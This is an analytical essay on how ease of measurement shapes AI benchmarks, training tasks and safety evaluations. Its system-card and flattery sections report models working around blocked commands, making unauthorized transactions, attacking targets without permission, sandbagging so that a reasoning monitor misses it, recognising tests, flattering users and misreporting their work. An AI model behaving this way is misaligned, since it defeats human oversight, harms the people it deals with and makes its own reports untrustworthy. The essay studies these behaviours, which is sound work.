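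The interviewees weighed validity (whether the target captures the intended concept) against how well a model could predict the target, how simple the target was, how much data and effort it would require, and whether it would work at other institutions. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance. One wanted an AU-ROC of at least 0.7, which means the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't at least 70% of the time. No such number exists for validity, and the interviewees were more willing to compromise on it. Guerdan and colleagues warn of "standard erosion," in which a team relaxes its requirements a little with each revision, and they saw signs of it in several projects.

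There were exceptions. One data scientist built a model that accurately predicted celiac disease test results, then realized that doctors had tested only patients who already looked sick. The model was meant for all patients in a general clinic, and the team dropped it when no fix seemed feasible. Another data scientist changed the metric for an essay-scoring model after finding that the model almost never gave the top mark when tuned to the standard metric. Some students rewrote their essays dozens of times trying to get that mark.

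The study recruited 15 people through the researchers' own contacts, so it can't estimate how common this is, and none of the projects involved training a chatbot. But it describes a process that paper counts would miss. When complications were hard to predict, the diabetes researcher's project kept its general goal and changed what it measured, so a count of research on diabetic complications would still include it. If AI developers do the same, a behavior can appear to get plenty of attention while most of the work goes to a version of it that is easier to score.

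### Goals without an agreed answer

More or better data would have solved many of the interviewees' problems, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for alignment and safety. In their account, early AI researchers asked whether machines could behave intelligently, and they could avoid arguing about what intelligence was by choosing tasks whose answers didn't depend on the evaluator, such as whether a photograph contains a bird or who has won a game of Go. Researchers now also ask whether machines can behave intelligently while remaining aligned, interpretable and safe. People have to decide what those words require through deliberation, and they disagree. Lotfi and colleagues cite a result showing that several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once.

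The main worry is that researchers will settle too early on whatever they can already score. Decades of experience gave people reason to trust that better results on capability benchmarks meant real progress. Nobody has established the same for measures such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. A field that optimizes such a measure may make rapid progress on the wrong thing and never develop the concepts it needs.

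Lotfi and colleagues quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who in 2024 compared machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm. He described the field as fixing on goals that allow hill climbing and said it "ignores" the rest. This is close to the exclusion version of the claim, but it is an observation about the field's culture, and "ignores" is stronger than the evidence Lotfi and colleagues supply.

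Their historical cases mostly concern neglected methods. In the 1990s, many researchers lost interest in neural networks, partly because support vector machines did about as well on the benchmarks of the time. A February 1999 leaderboard for handwritten digit recognition, reproduced in *Datasets*, lists error rates of 0.8% for the best support vector machine and 0.7% for the best neural network. Neural networks for translation existed by 1997 but only became competitive around 2014, after computing power, data and training methods had improved. Benchmarks may have delayed progress in both cases. But people could score digit recognition and translation throughout, so these cases don't show what happens to a problem that nobody can score.

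The paper also contains evidence against exclusion. It lists awards for alignment and safety research at major conferences in 2023, 2024 and 2025, dedicated teams at the leading AI companies, and government institutes for AI safety. All of this work has goals that, according to the paper, have no settled measure of success.

The line between safety and capability questions is less clear than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. A safety question can have a definite answer, such as whether an agent deleted a file without permission, and a capability question such as whether an essay is well written often lacks one. Their argument is strongest for behaviors with disputed standards, such as tact or political neutrality.

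Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but have conferences rank papers in several ways at once, so that a paper with a new idea but no better score could still get in. They also propose that funders protect exploratory work for a limited time. They admit that some of this work will fail, and that nobody can identify the discoveries the current system has prevented. Critics can fairly answer that this makes the harm from benchmarks impossible to check. Lotfi and colleagues reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which will prove essential. That analogy is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the loss is large.

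### Why benchmarks worked

Recht made that remark in a commentary on *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023), the best-known case for the system. Donoho attributes the speed of recent AI progress to researchers sharing their data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on public challenges with a fixed score. When researchers do all three, they can reproduce another team's result within minutes and start improving it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and thinks it matters more than any particular invention, including deep learning.

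Donoho thinks fields that lack one of the three habits move more slowly. Much computational science shares data and code but has no challenge to focus a wide audience on improving one number, and clinical medicine often can't share patient data. Donoho expects other fields to speed up as they adopt the same habits. Recht agrees with much of this. In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) calls the three habits powerful tools for reducing uncertainty and would like researchers to study why they work so well.

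This defense also partly supports the critics, because if a shared score makes research much faster, problems without one will fall behind even if just as many people work on them. But Donoho's comparison between fields is informal, and fields with easy scoring may also have had easier problems or more money.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research and encourage gaming, and asks why benchmarks worked anyway. Statisticians had advised researchers to lock test data away and use it only once. Researchers instead put it online and tested against it many thousands of times, which should have produced models that did well only on those examples.

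Rankings of models seem to hold up much better than their scores. *Datasets* describes an experiment in which Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by an amount equal to about five years of progress. But the models that had done best on the old images generally did best on the new ones. According to Hardt, the main models of the ImageNet period even kept their ranking when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size.

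Public scoring can also bring attention to a neglected idea. By 1998, researchers had proposed recommending movies with matrix factorization, which predicts people's tastes from patterns in their ratings. Matrix factorization became prominent only after it beat the usual methods in the Netflix Prize, a contest that began in 2006 and drew 44,014 entries.

This is good evidence that a benchmark can identify better methods for its own task and similar ones. It doesn't show that the field chose the right tasks. ImageNot's images are very different from ImageNet's, but both benchmarks test image classification, which a computer can grade.

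Hardt also thinks the old success may not last. Language models train on so much of the internet that one model may beat another just because it has seen more material like the test. Rankings that combine many tasks are unstable, and adding a weak model can change which top model comes first. As models overtake the people who grade them, developers use other models as judges, which tend to favor their own answers. Statistical corrections using a few human verdicts help only a little. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would.

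### Neglect or only concentration

There is strong evidence that research concentrates on scored problems, at least up to 2020, but much weaker evidence that researchers neglect unscored ones. Hutchinson's finding that 195 of 200 papers evaluated a model suggests that work without a score rarely gets into these conferences. But such work may appear elsewhere, and the sample can't show how many people gave up on a problem because they couldn't score it. Lotfi and colleagues point to a 2020 analysis of 110,000 AI papers, which found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, but they accept that computing costs and industry influence also contributed.

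It is hard to argue that researchers exclude problems they cannot score, because they worked on machine translation for decades before BLEU, a widely used automatic score, appeared in 2002. Interest in safety research has also grown without an agreed measure of safety. Unscored problems seem likely to receive a smaller share of research, given what funders and conferences have rewarded, but nobody can estimate how much smaller from records of scored work. An estimate would require a list of problems from outside the research literature, such as the list of human occupations that a 2026 study compared with the benchmarks for AI agents.

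## What developers build training tasks and tests for

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which contain 72,342 tasks in total, with O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 jobs and their duties. O*NET includes jobs regardless of how easy they are to score, so the comparison gives some idea of the work that benchmarks leave out.

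Many large benchmarks repeat one kind of task with small changes, so the researchers analyzed a sample of 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 matched each task to the kinds of work it involves, and people checked some of the matches and agreed with about 90% of those. Another model classified each job duty as mainly digital or mainly physical.

The field of computing and mathematics dominates the benchmarks, although it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other fields where people do most of their work on computers get very little attention:

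| Field | Duties that are digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

These are shares of 19,179 examples, more than the number of sampled tasks, presumably because one task can count towards several fields. Management has about 270 examples and legal work about 60. Most of the large benchmarks contributed only a few hundred tasks to the sample. WorkArena, for instance, contributed 300 of its 16,833. The shares therefore indicate how many benchmark designers chose a field better than they indicate how many tasks exist in it.

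The skills the tasks require are similarly lopsided. Many tasks involve getting information or working with computers, which by the researchers' weighting make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Few involve interacting with other people, which is part of almost every job, though two of the 43 benchmarks test social behavior, and one of those has 3,860 tasks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience influences benchmark design more than employment or economic value does. They think designers favor fields where instructions are easy to write and success is easy to verify, which fits the verifier's law. They didn't test this against other explanations, such as that AI companies can sell coding tools, that their employees know how to code, or that the internet is full of code. Public benchmarks are also only a small part of what developers build, and most of the rest is private.

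### The market for training tasks

Developers buy many of their training tasks from other companies. For a newsletter that the research group Epoch AI published in early 2026, Barber and Denain asked 18 people in this market what developers want, nine in conversation and nine in writing. Some worked at startups that build the tasks, and others at AI labs. One startup employee estimated that requests for training material outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

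A training task consists of an instruction and a grader. The model follows the instruction in an environment, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a website. On an imitation of Airbnb, for example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a program would check its answer.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

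Training on a task often costs more than buying it. The company Mechanize estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing power per task. Suppose a lab can buy either a $500 task with a doubtful grader or a $2,000 task with a reliable one. With computing included, the two cost $2,900 and $4,400. If all the expensive tasks work, the cheap ones are a worse buy when more than about a third of them are useless. Labs therefore have a good reason to pay extra for reliable graders, and to avoid work that nobody can grade reliably at a reasonable price. The interviewees judged a task's quality above all by whether a model could get a high score by cheating.

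Developers first built tasks for mathematics and coding. Interest in mathematics may now be declining, partly because skills learned on math tasks don't carry over well to other work. Coding tasks remain in high demand. Office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets, is one of the main areas of growth. One founder expected office tasks to "explode" in 2026 because labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable."

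The founder's statement is the most direct testimony that ease of measurement affects what labs buy, but it is the opinion of one person who sells environments. The founder also named two conditions, that a task can be graded and that it is valuable, so an easily graded but worthless task should sell as badly as a valuable one that nobody can grade. The apparent decline in demand for mathematics tasks fits that.

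The order in which these tasks appeared is weaker evidence for the delay version of the claim than it seems. Barber and Denain point out that developers had earlier used reinforcement learning with human preferences and with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. So developers were training models on qualities as hard to grade as helpfulness before the boom in verifiable rewards. People in the industry tend to treat that work as a separate category, and it often involves different companies.

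If a task is hard to grade but good examples are easy to produce, a developer can also train the model to imitate the examples, without a grader. One interviewee had seen growing demand for this kind of training.

The grader can still miss things that matter within a task. A researcher at one of the newer labs noted that when many programs can pass the same tests, the tests don't reward the ones that are better designed.

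### Convenience and its rivals

Rough ratings of five kinds of work show why it is hard to separate ease of grading from the other explanations:

| Work | Easy to grade | Commercial demand | Expertise inside AI labs | Public data | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Low | High | Plenty | Early, perhaps now declining |
| Coding | Mostly | High | High | Plenty | Early and still high |
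| Office software | Often | High | Some | Little | Growing quickly |
| Management | Seldom | Unclear | Some | Little | Very low in benchmarks |
| Legal work | Partly | High | Low | Some | Very low in benchmarks |

Coding is easy to grade, has many paying customers, and is something researchers like and know well, so its popularity is almost no evidence of which advantage matters. Mathematics is more informative because it got early attention despite having few paying customers. Ease of grading would explain that attention, but so would researchers' liking for mathematics and their knowledge of it.

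Office software is probably the best test of whether developers' choice of tasks depends on the expertise and data they have. Labs had neither large public collections of office tasks nor many employees who had worked in accounts departments, but they paid for imitation websites and outside experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, and that the bottleneck is managing them and checking their work. A lack of expertise and data therefore seems to make tasks more expensive to build but not impossible, at least for companies with this much money. It may matter more for academic benchmarks, whose designers are mostly computer scientists with small budgets.

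Demand is harder to dismiss as an explanation for what developers build. Companies may not want to buy AI managers, even though managers earn a large share of all wages. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a better measure of demand than wages, a survey of which duties workers would like AI to take over. Its 130 tasks cover 35 occupations, including some in management and law. A model checks the work on each task against an average of about 36 yes-or-no criteria.

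JobBench shows that it is possible to grade at least some management and legal work, and that workers would like help with it. But ease of grading determined much of what went into the benchmark. Li and colleagues kept only duties they could evaluate and required each criterion to be so clear that two graders couldn't reasonably disagree. That standard probably excludes decisions about how to treat a struggling employee, though a manager's review of conflicting sales records can meet it. A study that counted occupations would record management as covered even if the benchmark included only tasks like the records review.

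The scores also suggest that agents don't necessarily perform better in fields with more benchmarks. In May 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, had its two lowest scores in management (38.8%) and in computing and mathematics (39.2%), though benchmark designers have given computing far more attention than management. The computing tasks may have been harder, so the similar scores don't show that this attention failed to improve performance.

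Ease of grading and commercial value together fit the evidence better than either does alone. Wang and colleagues' emphasis on convenience is plausible for public benchmarks, whose designers don't have to sell anything. It is less convincing for the labs' own spending, which has gone to fields with high demand even where graders were expensive to build. A proper test would compare fields that match in demand, expertise and data but differ in how easy they are to grade, and nobody seems to have done this.

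### Safety questions in public benchmarks

Safety tests are a useful comparison because few customers pay for them directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess severe risks. An accompanying code of practice lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies relevant to those risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into these 22 categories. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's agreement with experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

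None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research, and none were about collusion or conflict with other AI systems. Five questions were about autonomy and 15 about seeking power, compared with more than 100,000 about hallucination.

The large numbers are much less reliable than the zeros. Most of the hallucination questions come from the general-knowledge test MMLU, because the model classified ordinary exam questions as tests of hallucination if a wrong answer would be a false statement. *Bench-2-CoP* lists 115,700 questions for MMLU, but the test has about 14,000, and nearly all the rest appear to be practice questions distributed with it. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, the model classified 1,852 as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. This seems to be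 a sorting error, since most of the exam's questions have nothing to do with causing harm, though Prandi and colleagues take it as a sign that the exam is oriented toward future risks.

The zeros are probably correct for these six benchmarks, but the choice of benchmarks made zeros likely. Prandi and colleagues listed the tests that five large developers used in their public documents, then removed coding and mathematics tests as having little direct relevance to safety. However, a model's ability to write software is evidence of whether it could automate AI research. The initial list also included SecureBio's biology tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used. The final six benchmarks exclude those tests, so the count of 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities underestimates what developers were testing.

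Five of the six were established tests from before 2025, and they consist mostly of questions with fixed answers. This format tests knowledge much better than conduct. To find out whether a model evades oversight, a tester has to give it a task, someone to watch it and a chance to hide what it is doing. A multiple-choice question about oversight would mainly measure whether the model knows the approved answer.

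Developers were already testing some of the missing behaviors. The AI Agent Index, a catalog of AI agents and their safety reporting, lists autonomy and deceptive alignment (a model only pretending to share its developer's aims) among the risks Google evaluated for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prandi and colleagues knew that companies also commissioned confidential tests from outside organizations. They argue that tests that don't follow a shared public standard don't help a regulator compare companies. That is a fair point about accountability, but because companies run these other tests, the study can't show what developers neglect.

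### What release reports cover

The system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model, is a better place to look. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers far more behaviors than the six benchmarks. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. "None" means the card's sections on model safety, alignment and monitoring contain neither a score nor a description of the problem.

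| Behavior | Coverage | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a blocked command | Score | 5%, then 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | Score | 64%, then 19% |
| Making unauthorized transactions, with the default safety instructions | Score | 7.4%, then 4.3% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board for agents | Score | 52%, then 0% |
| Giving misleading reports about coding work | Score | Fell to about a quarter |
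| Handling emotional reliance in long simulated conversations | Score | Improved |
| Using good judgment in unfamiliar situations | Description | OpenAI describes the training but gives no direct score |
| Contact between agents working for the same user | Description | OpenAI noticed it but hasn't measured it |
| Conflict between agents | None | – |
| Users trusting wrong answers too readily | None | – |
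| Behavior drifting over many sessions | None | – |

Most of the categories for which *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions now have some kind of test. Several tests cover evading oversight. In one, OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI published this result even though it reflects badly on Astra, the new model, which is evidence against the idea that developers report only flattering scores.

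OpenAI also judged that Astra's capacity for AI self-improvement was below the company's "High" threshold. The closest thing to a self-replication test in the monitoring section is a set of sabotage exercises in which OpenAI told the model to do a secret side task, such as moving protected weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or launching an unapproved version of a model. These exercises measure whether the model can do such things unnoticed when told to, not whether it would try on its own.

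There are also signs that gaps close with time. Chan found that the GPT-5.3 Codex report had a gap on asking for approval. The later Astra card includes tests in simulated workplaces where the model has to follow a policy on when to get the user's consent, with separate rates for unauthorized purchases, messages and deletions. This looks like a fairly short delay, though Astra is a different kind of product and the tests may have existed internally before.

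Incidents seem to prompt many of the new tests. Earlier OpenAI models had caused a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in connection with some very difficult hacking problems. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest of these problems and planted a second, easier target that the model had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. An incident makes a behavior hard to ignore and gives developers a realistic scenario to copy in a test. Behaviors that cause no dramatic incident are therefore harder to notice and evaluate.

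OpenAI built the tests on blocked commands and on warnings after Astra had finished training, so scores on those tests can't have caused these two improvements, which were among the biggest. Astra's training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, so a grader was scoring related behavior. But a count of published evaluations would make it look as though work on these two behaviors began only after training ended.

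### What a score leaves open

A test for a behavior can miss situations in which it occurs, so someone who sees only a good score might wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's test, but it did attack outside targets in simulated hacking challenges run by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the internet seemed to have been left accessible by accident. When the rules didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against those targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Astra couldn't reach any real systems, and the institute isn't sure how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake affected its actions.

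Models also increasingly recognize tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that this has made safety testing before release less reliable. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo found low rates of misbehavior, but it had only three days and doesn't regard those rates as substantial evidence either way. So honest conduct has become harder to evaluate as models have improved, even though developers now have more tests for it.

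Other developers' reports from 2026 also combine scores with descriptions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) measures safety-relevant behavior under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. It also assesses harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from its framework. Since both developers have access to similar methods, this difference suggests that what developers test depends on their priorities as well as on what they can measure.

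When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it reported an overall level of misaligned behavior from an automated assessment that covers behaviors such as deception and cooperation with misuse. A combined figure makes models easy to compare, but it can hide a behavior that gets worse. Anthropic gave more detail in the full system card, including that the models needed improvement in some areas of child safety. It mostly dealt with these problems by changing the standing instructions that its Claude app gives the model, and planned to address them through training in future releases. Anthropic could already measure the problems well enough to report them, so a slow training cycle can delay a fix even when evaluation isn't the obstacle.

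Developers sometimes use written descriptions when they have no good score for a behavior. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a largely qualitative section on people's experiences with the model. Such a section can record that a model is tactful or tiresome without an agreed scale. It is much less useful than a score for comparing two versions of a model, and a training procedure can't use it directly.

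The entry on good judgment in OpenAI's card is the clearest evidence here against the idea that developers exclude behaviors they can't easily evaluate. OpenAI trains its models on many examples of how the Model Spec applies to real situations, including what common sense looks like when a model acts through tools. It wants the models to apply that judgment in new situations, but has no single measure of whether they do. OpenAI may still use graders for individual examples, and its other alignment tests capture some of the results, but it evidently didn't wait for a reliable test of judgment before trying to teach it.

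OpenAI noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user communicate with each other, and it acknowledges that none of its measurements capture this. It is developing more evaluations of how agents communicate. This case is worth following because, if training on the behavior begins soon after a test appears, it would be a clear example in support of the delay version.

Most of the behaviors with no coverage in the table can't be detected in a single conversation. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that some of the most serious failures look like ordinary use. For example, people may gradually come to trust a system more than it deserves, an assistant may store something false in its memory and treat it as fact months later, or an employee who officially reviews a system's decisions may lack the time or authority to overrule them.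 The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it can't show how common these failures are.

A developer could measure the first two only by following users or long-running agents for weeks or months. OpenAI's simulated conversations about emotional reliance come closest, but an artificial user in one long exchange is a poor substitute for a person who has relied on a chatbot every day for a year. The reviewer's lack of time or authority is the fault of the organization that uses the model, so no test of the model alone could detect it, and the developer may have little power to fix it.

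## Two test cases: flattery and confident guessing

Flattery and confident guessing are familiar faults in chatbots, but guessing is much easier to score. A tester only has to ask questions with known answers and count how often the model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. If ease of evaluation decided which behaviors developers fix, they would have fixed guessing first. Yet by April 2026 Anthropic had halved one kind of flattery, at least in its own tests, while in November 2026 OpenAI released a model that guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

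### How OpenAI shipped a flattering model

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces a reply that called a user's joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes more worrying cases, including replies that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

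OpenAI's Model Spec already included an explicit instruction not to be sycophantic, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Some of its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But no test in the release process tracked sycophancy.

Flattery was probably not too hard to test. Georgetown Law points to two public datasets for measuring it and cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained on human preferences often favored well-written flattery over accurate answers that contradicted the user. The datasets offered a rough test, and the study was a reason to run one. Georgetown Law puts more emphasis on OpenAI's priorities. It lists departures from the company's safety teams and a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing that April. Neither is direct evidence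 about this update, but a company in a hurry could easily skip a test it was able to build.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

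For example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs-up signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs-up signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Once the thumbs-up signal has more than a third of the weight, training favors flattery, even though the primary signal still scores candor above flattery by as much as before. An engineer who checked only the primary signal would find nothing wrong with it.

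Users' ratings are a poor guide to flattery because people often like being flattered. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that Anthropic found a similar pattern when it analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases, the conversations undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, and those users at first rated the conversations positively.

Before the launch, results on OpenAI's standard tests of math, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing a small number of users who got the new model with other users. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce and was very unlikely to reveal that the reward was the problem.

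The only warning came from staff who try out each new model by hand. Nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but a few said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over their impressions and launched the update.

By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to discourage flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI found and removed an excessively flattering model within five days without a flattery score. Developers evidently don't need a formal evaluation to notice a gross problem or undo it.

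Undoing an update is easier than improving a model, though. OpenAI already had a less flattering version and could reinstall it without grading anything. A subtler increase in flattery might also have gone unnoticed for months.

### What OpenAI did about its promise

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, let more people test models before release and expand its evaluations. In its longer account a few days later, OpenAI said it was adding flattery tests to the release process and promised to block launches based on qualitative signals.

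Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. It was still too early to judge the company's longer-term response.

Some later evidence suggests that testing expanded. In 2025, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not part of its release process. Less than a year and a half later, the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026 included a score for it. Emotional reliance isn't the same as flattery, but it is at least as hard to grade, so this change fits much better with the view that difficulty in grading delays testing than with the view that it prevents testing.

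It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. The public might never learn of a launch that OpenAI canceled because testers disliked the model, so outsiders mostly see the launches that went ahead. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that CEO Sam Altman acknowledged the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with" and said it would prioritize that in upcoming releases.

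Altman's remark is an unusually direct example of a company putting off work on a quality that is hard to score. OpenAI knew the models' personality was a weakness, released them for their intelligence and efficiency, and left the personality for later. Commercial pressure could have led to the same decision even if pleasantness were easy to measure. The remark doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, because a model can be tiresome without being harmful, and OpenAI never specified how bad a personality problem must be to stop a launch.

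### Flattery after Anthropic measured it

The most detailed public figures on flattery come from a rival company's study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, the user asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or how to handle a partner.

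A Claude model then judged each of these conversations for flattery, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It found flattery in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

The average alone would have been badly misleading. Questions about health and careers made up more than half of the sample. A release test that drew mostly on those questions could have found a rate well below 25% without covering the topics where the problem was worst.

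Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the largest number of flattering conversations. They made up 12% of the sample, or about 4,500 conversations. About a quarter of these, or 1,130, were flattering, which was a third of all the flattering conversations. Spirituality had the highest rate of flattery but got no training of its own. Anthropic had measured both equally well, so its choice depended on the number of people affected and not on measurement alone.

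The researchers then looked for causes. They noticed that users challenged Claude's assessment in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and that Claude flattered more when challenged (18% of conversations, compared with 9%). However, if a challenge had the same effect in every area, the extra challenges would raise the flattery rate by only about half a percentage point:

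(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5

Anthropic suggests a different common factor in the other relationship conversations, which is that Claude hears only one side of the story. Some users asked it to confirm that a partner was in the wrong, and others wanted it to find romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships, and trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on them with another copy of Claude as the grader. To test the result, the researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user, gave the new model the first part as if it had written the replies itself, and graded what it wrote next. The test is deliberately difficult because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 flattered half as often as its predecessor,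 Opus 4.6. It also did better on guidance in general.

Flattery fell soon after Anthropic measured it in detail. The conversations dated from March and April, and by April 30 Anthropic had trained the models, tested them and published the results. If developers usually act this quickly once they have a usable measure, much of the delay in fixing a behavior may come from building the measure.

But Anthropic declines to say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. The test conversations also came from earlier models' failures, which could put those models at a disadvantage. Claude models graded responses in both training and evaluation, and they may share blind spots about what counts as flattery, although people checked a small subset of the verdicts. The stress test used conversations that had already gone wrong,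 so it can't show whether the 9% rate in ordinary use has fallen.

Anthropic wanted Claude to give good guidance, which should avoid flattery, be honest and preserve the user's autonomy. Anthropic describes the last two principles as "more nuanced." It started with flattery, an established failure it already had a metric for, and has only begun to monitor the others. It is harder still to find out whether the advice improves anyone's life, because the transcripts end before people act on it. Ease of evaluation seems to have influenced which part of the goal Anthropic worked on first, much as the diabetes researcher's data influenced which complication to predict.

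Outsiders have also begun to score how models communicate. Artificial Analysis, which runs the factual knowledge benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also runs AA-PersonalityBench, which rates 30 personality traits. Such tests could eventually show whether publicly scoring a behavior changes it, without relying on developers to grade their own models.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

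Because an answer key is enough to catch many invented facts, a lack of graders can't explain why models still produce them.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, blame hallucinations on how graders award points. They divide the problem into two stages.

The errors begin when a model first learns from text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

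Post-training could then teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, and no guess, however unlikely to be right, scores lower than "I don't know."

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 400 and scores 60%. The other guesses on all 400, gets 80 right and 320 wrong, and scores 68%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would prefer it.

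The remedy is an old one that several school exams have used, including earlier versions of the SAT. The grader subtracts points for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the right penalty is t / (1 − t). With a chance p of being right, answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the average score for an answer at different levels of confidence. "I don't know" always scores zero.

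| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty of 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty of 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, the candid model in the example still has 600 points, while the guesser drops from 680 to 360.

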